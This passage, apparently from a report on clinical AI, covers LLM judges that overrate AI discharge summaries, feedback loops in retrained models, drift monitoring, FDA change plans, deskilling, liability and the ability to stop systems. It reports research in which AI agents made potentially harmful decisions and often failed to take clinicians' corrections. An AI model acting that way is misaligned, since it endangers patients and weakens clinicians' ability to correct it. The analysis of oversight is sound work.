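The experts chose the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but the judge chose it in only 66.3%. A developer who relied on this judge would overestimate the quality of the AI's writing and might train the next version to produce more of what the judge rates highly. The judge also rated texts as more accurate than the experts did, which is a dangerous kind of error.

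The 10% miss rate for serious errors is hard to compare with that of clinicians in the automation bias experiments, who missed at least half. The tasks were very different, and this study counted only errors that an expert had already marked. The judge that caught the most errors also raised many false alarms. Pakull and colleagues suggest using such judges to pick out texts for people to check, which seems sensible. Closed models might do better, but the team tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

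An AI judge's agreement rate also depends on which experts it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one clinician accepted 52% of the AI's answers and another 70%, and all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A developer could choose the comparison that makes the judge look best. *AI Consilium* recommends checking the judge against doctors separately for each criterion, because a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be poor at judging whether a treatment is safe.

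### When a model changes its own training data

Patients, treatments and equipment change, so developers retrain models on newer records. They can automate this, with a rule that the new version goes live if it beats the old one on recent patients. That rule can fail precisely because the old model worked. Here is an invented example:

1. Under usual care, 300 of every 1,000 patients with a certain pattern of test results die. The first model learns that their risk is 30%.
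2. The hospital sets an alarm for any risk above 25%. Staff treat these patients earlier, and deaths fall to 200.
3. The records now show the same pattern with a 20% death rate. They don't show that the alarm was the reason.
4. The system retrains the model, which learns that the risk is 20%. This matches recent patients better than 30% does, so the new version passes its test.
5. The alarm no longer goes off. Staff return to usual care, and deaths rise to 300 again.

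As in the asthma problem, treatment hides the risk, but here the model itself led to that treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same process for septic shock.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used hospital records to simulate retraining models on data from patients whose care the models had already affected. One model predicted death after admission to intensive care and was set to catch 90% of deaths. The researchers assumed that only 5% of its correct alarms saved a patient. After one retraining, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model that had never affected care. Its specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, so 730 of every 1,000 survivors would have set off a false alarm instead of 560. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially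 unreliable over time* (2023), the published version of the study found that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients with a low predicted risk, and that 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared would die as a result. These assumed deaths may account for much of the loss. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, but its size in a real hospital is unknown.

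A model can also cause the outcomes it predicts. Suppose doctors give less treatment to patients whom a model predicts will do badly, and more of those patients die as a result. The model then looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays good, and that a fall in performance can even be a sign that the model is helping.

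This problem has arisen in Scotland. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that when the team was preparing the fourth version of the national risk score, GPs could already see the third and might have acted on it.

One remedy is to record when a prediction changed a patient's care. In their simulation, Vaid and colleagues tried removing those patients from the new training data, or marking them, but neither fully restored specificity. Another is to hide the score for a random group of patients, so that the records still show what happens without the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs such data. If the model helps patients, however, those whose scores are hidden get worse care so that the model can be improved for future patients.

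### What monitoring can detect without an expert

Retraining is supposed to correct drift, but a hospital first has to notice it. Some of the warning signs cost almost no expert time.

| Signal | What it requires | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in patients, images or missing data | Software | Same day | Whether the model has become less accurate |
| Share of patients the model flags | Software | Same day | Extra errors that barely change the share |
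| How often clinicians override the model | Clinicians who review cases | Same day | Errors in cases nobody reviews |
| Whether predicted risks match what happened | Recorded outcomes | Days to years later | Outcomes that the model itself changed |
| How often the model misses disease | Expert labels or later diagnoses | After an audit, or when patients fall ill | Rare errors, if the sample is small |

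Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, followed a model through six years of data from an Australian emergency department. The model used what staff knew when patients arrived to predict which of them would need a bed. The mix of patients' complaints differed greatly from the training data in all but one quarter, so an alarm based on that mix would have been on almost constantly. The original model's AUROC held up well, averaging 0.875 compared with 0.860 in training. But its forecast of the beds needed each day, which is what the hospital would use, went from almost exactly right on average to 7.4 beds off.

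Retraining every six months reduced this error to 4.0 beds, and doing it every three months was no better. Retraining was fairly safe here because nobody had acted on the predictions, so they couldn't distort the later data. But *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study in which repeated updates could increase false alarms even when the AUC looked stable. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises laboratories to find the cause of a change before they retrain, and to decide in advance what level of error would make them stop using the software.

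A serious error may barely change the numbers that software can track on its own. In the earlier eye-screening example, the software flagged 2,861 of 10,000 people and missed 123 with sight-threatening disease. Suppose a new camera reduces the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The software would then miss 246 people, twice as many, but still flag 2,738. In a clinic that screens 1,000 people a month, that is about 12 fewer flags, which is within normal monthly variation.

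Without an audit, the clinic might not learn of the problem until those patients came back a year or two later or noticed they were losing their sight. Breast screening has a similar delay with interval cancers. A model that predicts hospital admission, by contrast, can be checked the next day. The longer the wait for an outcome, the more a service needs experts to read a random sample in the meantime.

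### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, a significant change to an AI device can require a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker avoid this for changes that the agency has approved in advance. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan:

- **A description of modifications**, which sets out exactly what the maker may change.
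- **A modification protocol**, which explains how the maker will develop and test each change, and what results it must achieve.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks.

A plan might cover retraining on new scans, for example. It does not give blanket permission for a device to keep learning by itself, be put to new uses, or have its model replaced without restriction, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, which summarises the FDA's final guidance of August 2025.

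The maker of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has used such a plan to retrain its software. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and that the maker had to show it was no worse than the original for particular groups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and test data.

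This is a sensible way to save expert time because regulators examine the method once instead of every update. But it depends on how good the tests in the plan are. Both a retrained version of the asthma model and the model in the feedback loop could meet every accuracy target. For software that influences treatment, a plan should therefore also say how the maker will account for that influence in new data, and require a clinician to check which patients' predictions have changed most and why.

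*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a plan for only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%). It is much harder to find out how many devices are monitored once they are in use. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses plans for detecting drift after a product goes on sale. But a draft does not oblige makers to have such a plan, and having one would not show that a hospital is checking its own results.

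## Can staff still correct the system, stop it and take over?

Monitoring protects patients only if staff can act on the problems it reveals, and they can often do less than a hospital's policy implies. Telling an AI system about an error often fails to fix it. Switching off software that has replaced trained readers can leave thousands of images unread within weeks. It is less clear whether doctors also lose skill by working with AI.

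### Telling an AI system that it is wrong

Overriding software is simple when it makes only one decision. If a grader changes the result for an eye photograph, the patient gets the grader's result and the software has nothing more to do. Overriding an AI agent that makes a series of decisions over several days is harder, because the agent keeps making decisions after the doctor corrects it.

Chen and colleagues studied this using 300 cases: 96 admissions to a cardiology department in China, 96 from a database of American hospital records, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, the AI received only the results a doctor would have had by then, and it had to choose tests and treatments and decide where the patient should go next. They never showed it what the real doctors had thought or done.

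Runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis often included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. This happened in 55.2% of such runs on Chinese admissions, 76.2% on American admissions and 39.6% on teaching cases. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent. A reviewer who checks only the final diagnosis would miss these decisions.

To test correction, the researchers went back to the first serious error in a run, kept everything before it the same, and continued the case in four ways. In the first, the AI got no feedback. In the second, it was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In the third, it got a structured correction giving the problem, the right action and the clinical reason, and in the fourth, it got the same content in ordinary prose. Three people with clinical backgrounds rated each of 150 such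 errors without knowing which feedback the AI had received, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements.

| Outcome | After a bare rejection | After a structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| AI fixed the original error at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| AI fixed it, and the new decision was defensible and carried no serious risk | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision followed within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

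The prose version worked about as well as the structured one (72.6%), so the content of the correction seems to matter much more than its format. But only about 40 of every 100 errors that received a structured correction ended in a safe recovery. In another 21, the AI fixed the error and then made a new unsafe decision. In 13 more, it fixed the error but still did not reach a defensible decision. It failed to fix the other 26.

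The corrections themselves rarely introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI keeps following a correction after it is out of date. For example, a doctor might tell an agent on Monday to withhold a blood thinner until a scan has ruled out bleeding. If the scan is clear on Tuesday but the agent still withholds the drug, the patient is at risk of a clot.

These were replays of old records, so no patient was at risk, and the ratings measure potential harm. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as harmful. When ten clinicians rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least 100 of the 150 errors came from fairly small open models that a hospital could run itself, and the best commercial models may respond better to a bare rejection.

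Even so, the results suggest that an accept-or-reject button works poorly if rejecting an output sends the case back to the AI for another try. About three-quarters of those errors could remain, and the doctor would have to notice each one again. The button can work well if the doctor takes over the decision after rejecting an output. As a rough illustration, if doctors caught 42% of errors, as the Kenyan clinicians did with harmful recommendations, the AI would fix about one error in ten when doctors only rejected its outputs, and about three in ten when they gave full corrections.

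A better design would have the doctor say what is wrong and what should happen instead, repeat this when new results arrive, and have a person check the next few decisions. These steps take time. Overriding an AI tool can already be more work than agreeing with it, and filling in a box for clinical reasons adds to that work. A hospital that expects an agent to save doctors' time should count the time they spend correcting it.

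### Who can stop it, and how quickly

People can stop a clinical AI system for one patient, for a group or site, or altogether. The EU's AI Act will require a way to interrupt high-risk systems, but it leaves each hospital to decide who may interrupt them. The table below follows Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, with some additions.

| Action | Who needs the authority | What would usually prompt it |
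|---|---|---|
| Override of one case | The clinician who reads the image or treats the patient | An output that does not fit the patient |
| Suspension for a group or site | The clinical lead, or a senior clinician on duty | A cluster of overrides, incident reports or complaints from staff |
| Full shutdown in one hospital | The people responsible for clinical safety | Serious harm, a cyber-attack, or a fault that nobody can confine to one group |
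| Withdrawal from all hospitals | The regulator | Reports from several hospitals, or a failed audit |

A radiologist who sees one wrong result can't tell whether it is a one-off. Someone has to look across many cases, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that senior staff do so weekly or monthly, and after any incident. If a faulty update causes five extra errors a day, about 150 could occur before a committee that meets monthly acts. It would be safer to let a senior clinician on duty suspend the system whenever they suspect a fault, including at night and on weekends, and have the committee decide later whether to restart it.

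Gaube and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in air traffic control. Controllers can temporarily disable particular AI functions and go back to manual procedures, and supervisors decide whether the whole system stays on.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI tool that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient less than a month earlier, and nurses had reported that there were far too many alerts. A researcher who later studied the episode recalls levels that "felt untenable", according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

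*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the nurses were right about the numbers. Three weeks after their first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts a day (1,363, up from 953).

The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy. The model may have been right to flag more people, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Pausing the alerts could still make sense, because staff can respond to only a limited number, and many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals that use AI alerts must be able to assess them and turn them off quickly.

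Michigan could stop using the model fairly easily because it only gave advice. Nurses and doctors were still at the bedside and could look for sepsis as they had before. Stopping is a much harder decision for a hospital that has let software replace the people who did the work.

### When switching off is dangerous

For some devices, simply stopping would harm the patient. Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes is called a closed loop because the device acts on its own measurements. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the background insulin, often while the person sleeps. If the pump just stopped, the person could develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. These pumps therefore typically return to a pre-programmed background dose when they lose the sensor's signal.

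The person wearing the pump can also suspend the automation, check their glucose with a finger-prick and set the dose by hand. To do this, they have to remember how to work out a dose. Gaube and colleagues treat the patient as the main overseer, sometimes with help from a parent or school nurse, but warn that automation may make users less watchful.

Screening software needs a safe state too. If it stops halfway through a batch, the unread images should go into a queue for people to read. A system that treated "no result" as "no disease" would send patients home without anyone having looked at their images.

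### Where no clinician is available to step in

Some clinics adopt AI because they have no specialist. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software called CAD4TB reads chest X-rays. The software is attractive partly because it can work at remote sites without a trained reader or an internet connection. It may therefore clear a patient who has tuberculosis when no radiologist has seen the X-ray. According to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells these patients that software made the judgement, and they have no formal way to ask for a human reading. In Ghana, phone chatbots advise people on whether to seek care, with no clinician involved.

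Brown and Yamoah argue that every such system needs a built-in way for a patient or clinician to hold back its output until a person has reviewed it. They want health services to check for this before buying. Enforceable AI rules barely exist in the region, so a purchasing contract may be the best tool a health service has. Insisting on a review route is also much easier before a clinic has organised its work without one.

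Review is hard to offer when a clinic uses the software because nobody is available to do the review. Brown and Yamoah present their principles as hypotheses and want researchers to study whether clinics with few resources could apply them. A remote reader might be enough. If a clinic X-rays 200 people a day and 2% ask for a review, a radiologist in another city would have four images a day to read.

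However, a patient the software wrongly clears has little reason to ask for a review, so the clinic would also need to audit some cleared X-rays. A very strict rule could also do harm. If clinics that could not arrange a human reader had to stop screening, more people would live with untreated tuberculosis and spread it.

### A fallback needs people

A breast-screening service that examines 60,000 women a year, with two radiologists reading each examination, needs 120,000 readings. If it adopts an AI strategy that cuts readings by 63.6%, as in the Spanish trial, it needs about 43,700. If it then lets its staff shrink to match, it loses the capacity to do about 76,300 readings a year.

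| | Readings a week |
|---|---|
| Needed without AI, with two readers | About 2,310 |
| Needed without AI, with one reader | About 1,150 |
| Needed with AI, and all that the remaining staff can do | About 840 |

If the service has to switch off the AI, about 1,470 readings a week go undone. Even if the service dropped to one reader per examination, it would still be short by about 310 readings a week.

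After four weeks without the AI, about 2,900 women would be waiting for a result. Once the software was back, it could sort their examinations too, so radiologists would need to do only about 2,100 readings. If they could manage only 10% more than their usual work, they would take about six months to catch up. If a regulator had withdrawn the product permanently, the queue would grow by about 730 women a week until the service found more readers.

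This example is probably too pessimistic about the first year. Radiologists do other work, and a hospital could move some of them back to screening for a few weeks. The example becomes more realistic after several years, when some readers have retired and the service has not replaced them. Borrowing staff from a neighbouring service might help, unless that service uses the same product and lost it on the same day.

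Air traffic control has basic backup systems with just enough functions for aircraft already in the air to land safely. A hospital can also put its most urgent cases first, but new patients keep arriving, whereas controllers can stop other planes from taking off.

A more dependable option is to keep enough radiologists to read every examination once. The service would then cut its reading capacity by 50% instead of 63.6%. In a normal week, the radiologists would have time for about 310 extra readings, which they could use to audit a random sample of the examinations the AI had cleared. Over a year, they could check more than two in five of all cleared examinations. The audit would help the service find the AI's mistakes and keep the radiologists in practice at reading normal images, a skill they would need if the AI failed.

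### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Having enough staff helps little if they can no longer do the work unaided. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

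*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were part of a trial in which the date determined whether doctors used the AI. The study's main comparison included only colonoscopies done without AI.

In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians and found only this study.

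The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. If the doctors did miss more growths, the missed ones may have been mostly less dangerous, but the study was too small to be sure.

The centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

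Another reason for doubt is that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, doctors in the study's second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without AI in the first. A randomised trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same here, doctors whose skills had not declined would have found adenomas in about 21% of the later patients without AI, close to the actual figure of 22.4%.

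Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently. They suspect that deskilling also affects the comparison groups in randomised trials, making AI look more useful than it is. The Polish data can't show whether they are right. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

### Later studies are more reassuring

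*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
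| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. That would be nearly as large as the fall found in Poland, although the two studies counted different things.

The designs also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws a product for a year, but a hospital whose AI fails overnight is more like the Polish centres, because its staff were using the software the day before.

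Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their centre introduced AI and found no decline in detection when the doctors worked without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may get better for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

A change of habit seems more likely than a real loss of knowledge. In an eye-tracking experiment, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less thoroughly when there are no boxes. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the longer-term version of this "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise one part of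 the job less and pay more attention to others. They think this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

### Doctors who never learn to work without it

A trainee who has always worked with AI may lack the old habits that an experienced doctor may be able to recover. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had AI, but after adjustment they were no better without it than at the start. Each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so it provides little evidence about complete beginners. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's markings instead of searching the bowel lining systematically.

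There is some evidence on the other side. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had AI during their early training later did better colonoscopies. But this was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

Image reading may be a harder case, because the software can take whole examinations away from the trainee. In the earlier mammography example, it set aside 7,000 of 10,000 examinations as normal. A trainee there would see far fewer healthy breasts and have less chance to learn how much they vary. If the software failed, the trainee would suddenly have to clear thousands of normal images.

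The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial automation. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who only watches gets little practice but has to step in when conditions are abnormal, and so may need more skill than before. Bainbridge pointed out that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. One of the ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

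Nearly all the radiologists who would take over from screening software today learned to read mammograms without it, but many will have retired in 20 years. The comparison with industry isn't exact, because a plant operator may have only minutes to act, while a mammogram can usually wait a few days. That extra time doesn't help much if the available radiologists have never read mammograms without the software.

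### Practising without AI

The usual suggestion is regular practice with the AI turned off. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation without it, and separate audits of how well doctors do with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, and structured tests of competence. Bainbridge proposed much the same for plant operators, who could take manual control for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. These ideas are sensible, but the letters offer no evidence that they work in medicine, or of how much practice is enough.

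Clinicians who practise without AI on real patients may also miss disease that it would have helped them find. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that holds in ordinary care, adenomas would be found in about eight fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies done without AI. Many observational studies have found no such benefit, so the true number may be much lower. Image readers can avoid most of this risk by reading a mammogram before they see the software's result, and the patient still gets the benefit of both.

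A decline in one doctor's skill is hard to measure. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies done without AI before the change and another 820 after it. A doctor who did five a week would take more than three years to complete the second set. Hospitals will probably have to pool results across a department or, in specialties where doctors read images, test them on images with known answers.

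A planned day without the AI would test individual skill and also show whether the person on duty knows how to suspend the system, whether the images reach a human queue, and how fast the readers can work. In the breast-screening example, one working day without the AI would leave about 290 readings undone. If the software came back the next morning and the radiologists put in the same 10% of extra effort, they could catch up in under two weeks.

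## Who is responsible when no clinician made the decision?

Spare readers and practice days cost money, and an organisation is more likely to pay for them if it also has to pay for the errors they would prevent. At present, a doctor or hospital usually pays for an error, even if software did most of the work. American courts have barely begun to deal with autonomous clinical AI, while the EU is about to make it easier to bring claims against software makers.

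How liability is divided affects safety. In a hypothetical case, a fault in a maker's software injures 30 patients a year, each with losses of $100,000, and preventing these injuries would cost the maker $2 million a year. If the maker has to pay the full $3 million in losses, it saves money by preventing the injuries. If the doctors who approved the outputs pay 60%, the maker pays only $1.2 million, which is less than prevention would cost.

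In general, spending *K* on prevention saves the maker money only if *rsH* > *K*, where *H* is patients' losses, *r* is the share of those losses they recover, and *s* is the share of that recovery the maker pays. Many injured patients never make a claim, which lowers *r*. If patients recovered only half their losses, even a maker that paid every claim would lose $1.5 million a year, less than the cost of prevention. Makers also care about their reputation and about regulators. The doctors who pay the rest can't repair the software. They can only check its outputs more slowly or reject more of them, including correct ones.

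### American law

A patient in the United States who is injured after a doctor relied on AI can sue for malpractice, product liability or both. To win a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and that this caused the injury. No court has directly decided how AI changes that standard. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and may also be liable for its own, for example if it gives reviewers too little time.

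In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that the product was defective. This is difficult with a model whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, and American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. In many states, the maker of a prescription device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, so a doctor's involvement gives the maker a defence.

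In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. It is less clear whether the ruling would protect the maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening software, which reached the market through a different FDA pathway. The maker of decision support software that is exempt from FDA review can't use this defence, but it can argue that the clinician should have checked the software's advice.

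The closest decided cases involve older kinds of software. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a Washington appeals court upheld damages against the maker of a heart monitor whose faulty software burned a patient's heart during surgery. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that badly designed hospital software misled a doctor about an order. *Lowe* is more relevant because the doctor's involvement did not automatically protect the maker.

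Neither case shows what a court would do with software that decides by itself. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says the courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI prescriber has a doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

### When a clinician approves every output

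In the most familiar arrangement, a clinician approves each output and is accountable for it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes how a clinic could ask its doctors only to validate or flag the software's results, and give them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors would end up accepting nearly every result, but they would still be the people who approved it. The editorial borrows the term "liability sponge" for someone in this position, who absorbs blame that belongs partly to the software's maker or to the hospital that designed the work. Its main point, that doctors should not carry more liability than their actual control justifies, seems right.

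The best argument for holding a named doctor responsible is that it gives the patient a clear route to redress. The doctor owes the patient a duty of care, holds a licence and usually has insurance, and lawyers know how to bring claims against doctors. A claim against a software company may need experts to examine the model and its training data, and a small company may close before the case ends.

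Doctors' insurance may also cover errors that involve AI. An executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no exclusion for AI and would defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. Some other insurers were adding special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI.

This helps the injured patient but does little to prevent the next injury unless the maker eventually bears the cost. Insurers could charge more for poorly tested products, and hospitals could insist on contracts that let them recover damages from the maker. The maker would then have a reason to fix the software, and patients would keep their clear route to redress.

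### When the maker accepts liability

In 2019, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that puts liability for autonomous AI on the developer. MedTech Dive reported that the AMA considers developers "in the best position to manage issues of liability" that arise directly from a system's failure or misdiagnosis.

Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), welcomed the policy. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, called it "incredibly important" that developers of autonomous AI assume liability. The company has said it carries malpractice insurance for the product.

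This arrangement suits a product whose users can't check it. A primary care clinic buys eye-screening software because nobody there can read the photographs, so it would make little sense to blame the clinic for a wrong reading. The maker controls the training and updates, and it can see errors across many clinics that would look like bad luck at any one of them.

However, accepting liability does not mean paying every patient whose disease the software misses. A product that performs as well as its maker claimed is not necessarily defective, just as a doctor who misses a difficult case is not necessarily negligent. IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients with the disease in its main trial, and some patients missed in this way could lose their sight and receive nothing. A no-fault fund, like the US fund for vaccine injuries, could compensate them.

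A maker will also presumably accept liability only for use as instructed, so a clinic that photographs the wrong patients or ignores a warning about image quality may not be covered. Clinics should therefore check that the purchase contract includes the promise to accept liability, and not rely on a press release.

In June 2026, according to Awesome Capital (2026), the AMA resolved to seek laws requiring that AI tools be "used at the direction of the treating physician". This position is harder to reconcile with its 2019 policy, because a doctor who directs a tool is an obvious person to blame when it goes wrong.

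### Divided responsibility in Utah

Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah divide responsibility among several parties.

| Party | What it can do about errors | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Change the software and pay for more review | Damages, up to the limits of its insurance |
| Named physician | Set the protocol and review cases | A malpractice claim |
| State | Tighten or end the pilot | Public criticism, but Doctronic must cover claims against the two state offices involved |
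| Pharmacist | Question a renewal and send it to a doctor | A claim for the pharmacist's own mistakes |
| Patient | Give full answers and ask for a doctor | The injury itself |

Doctronic's terms have changed a great deal. Its *Terms of Service* (2024) had a section headed "Frequently Incorrect" and allowed people to use the service only to help them communicate with their own doctor. In March 2026, after the renewals had begun, Mello noted that the terms still disclaimed liability for harm, according to Stanford FSI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the medical board, listed updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements.

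The current version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* is much better for patients. Renewals are no longer subject to the free chatbot's disclaimers or to the general limit on damages, which can be as low as $200. Each renewal counts as the practice of medicine by a named physician, whether or not that physician reviews it.

Utah requires companies to insure themselves against AI-related malpractice or set aside their own funds, and does not let them broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients keep all their usual legal remedies. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, company officials told Medical Economics (2026).

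But Doctronic's terms make those remedies harder to use. Patients give up a jury trial and class actions, and most disputes go to private arbitration unless the patient opts out in writing within 30 days. The terms also exclude punitive damages and cap the company's total liability at its insurance limits, without giving the amounts. Suppose the policy pays at most $3 million a year, and a faulty update injures 20 patients who each lose $400,000. Their losses would total $8 million, but under the cap they would receive an average of at most $150,000 each. A court might refuse to enforce the cap, since the terms don't limit liability where the law forbids it. But someone would first have to challenge it, and arbitration rarely sets a precedent that would help other patients.

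Patients may also have to cover Doctronic's costs in a claim about a renewal, but only if they knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information, or materially breached the terms. Because the terms also forbid giving any incorrect information, Doctronic might argue that a patient who forgot to mention a drug had breached them. However, patients never have to pay for the company's own negligence.

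In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the state promised not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with patients or other providers. Yet the office has publicly described the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". The doctor can still face a malpractice claim, but the state has given up one of its main ways to discourage doctors from lending their names to prescriptions they never see.

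A named prescriber may help the company as well as patients. University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* summarises an article in which Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen ask whether AI prescribing breaks federal law, which requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe prescription drugs. Naming a doctor may help answer that objection, but perhaps not if the doctor never looks at the case. A 2026 American Medical Association resolution mentions a bill in Congress that would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe.

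The office also says it writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is hard to accept, because each escalation uses a doctor's time. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may know the patient best but gets no alert about the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

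### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update can bring them under the new one. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't invoke the new directive directly against a private company and may have to use the old national rules.

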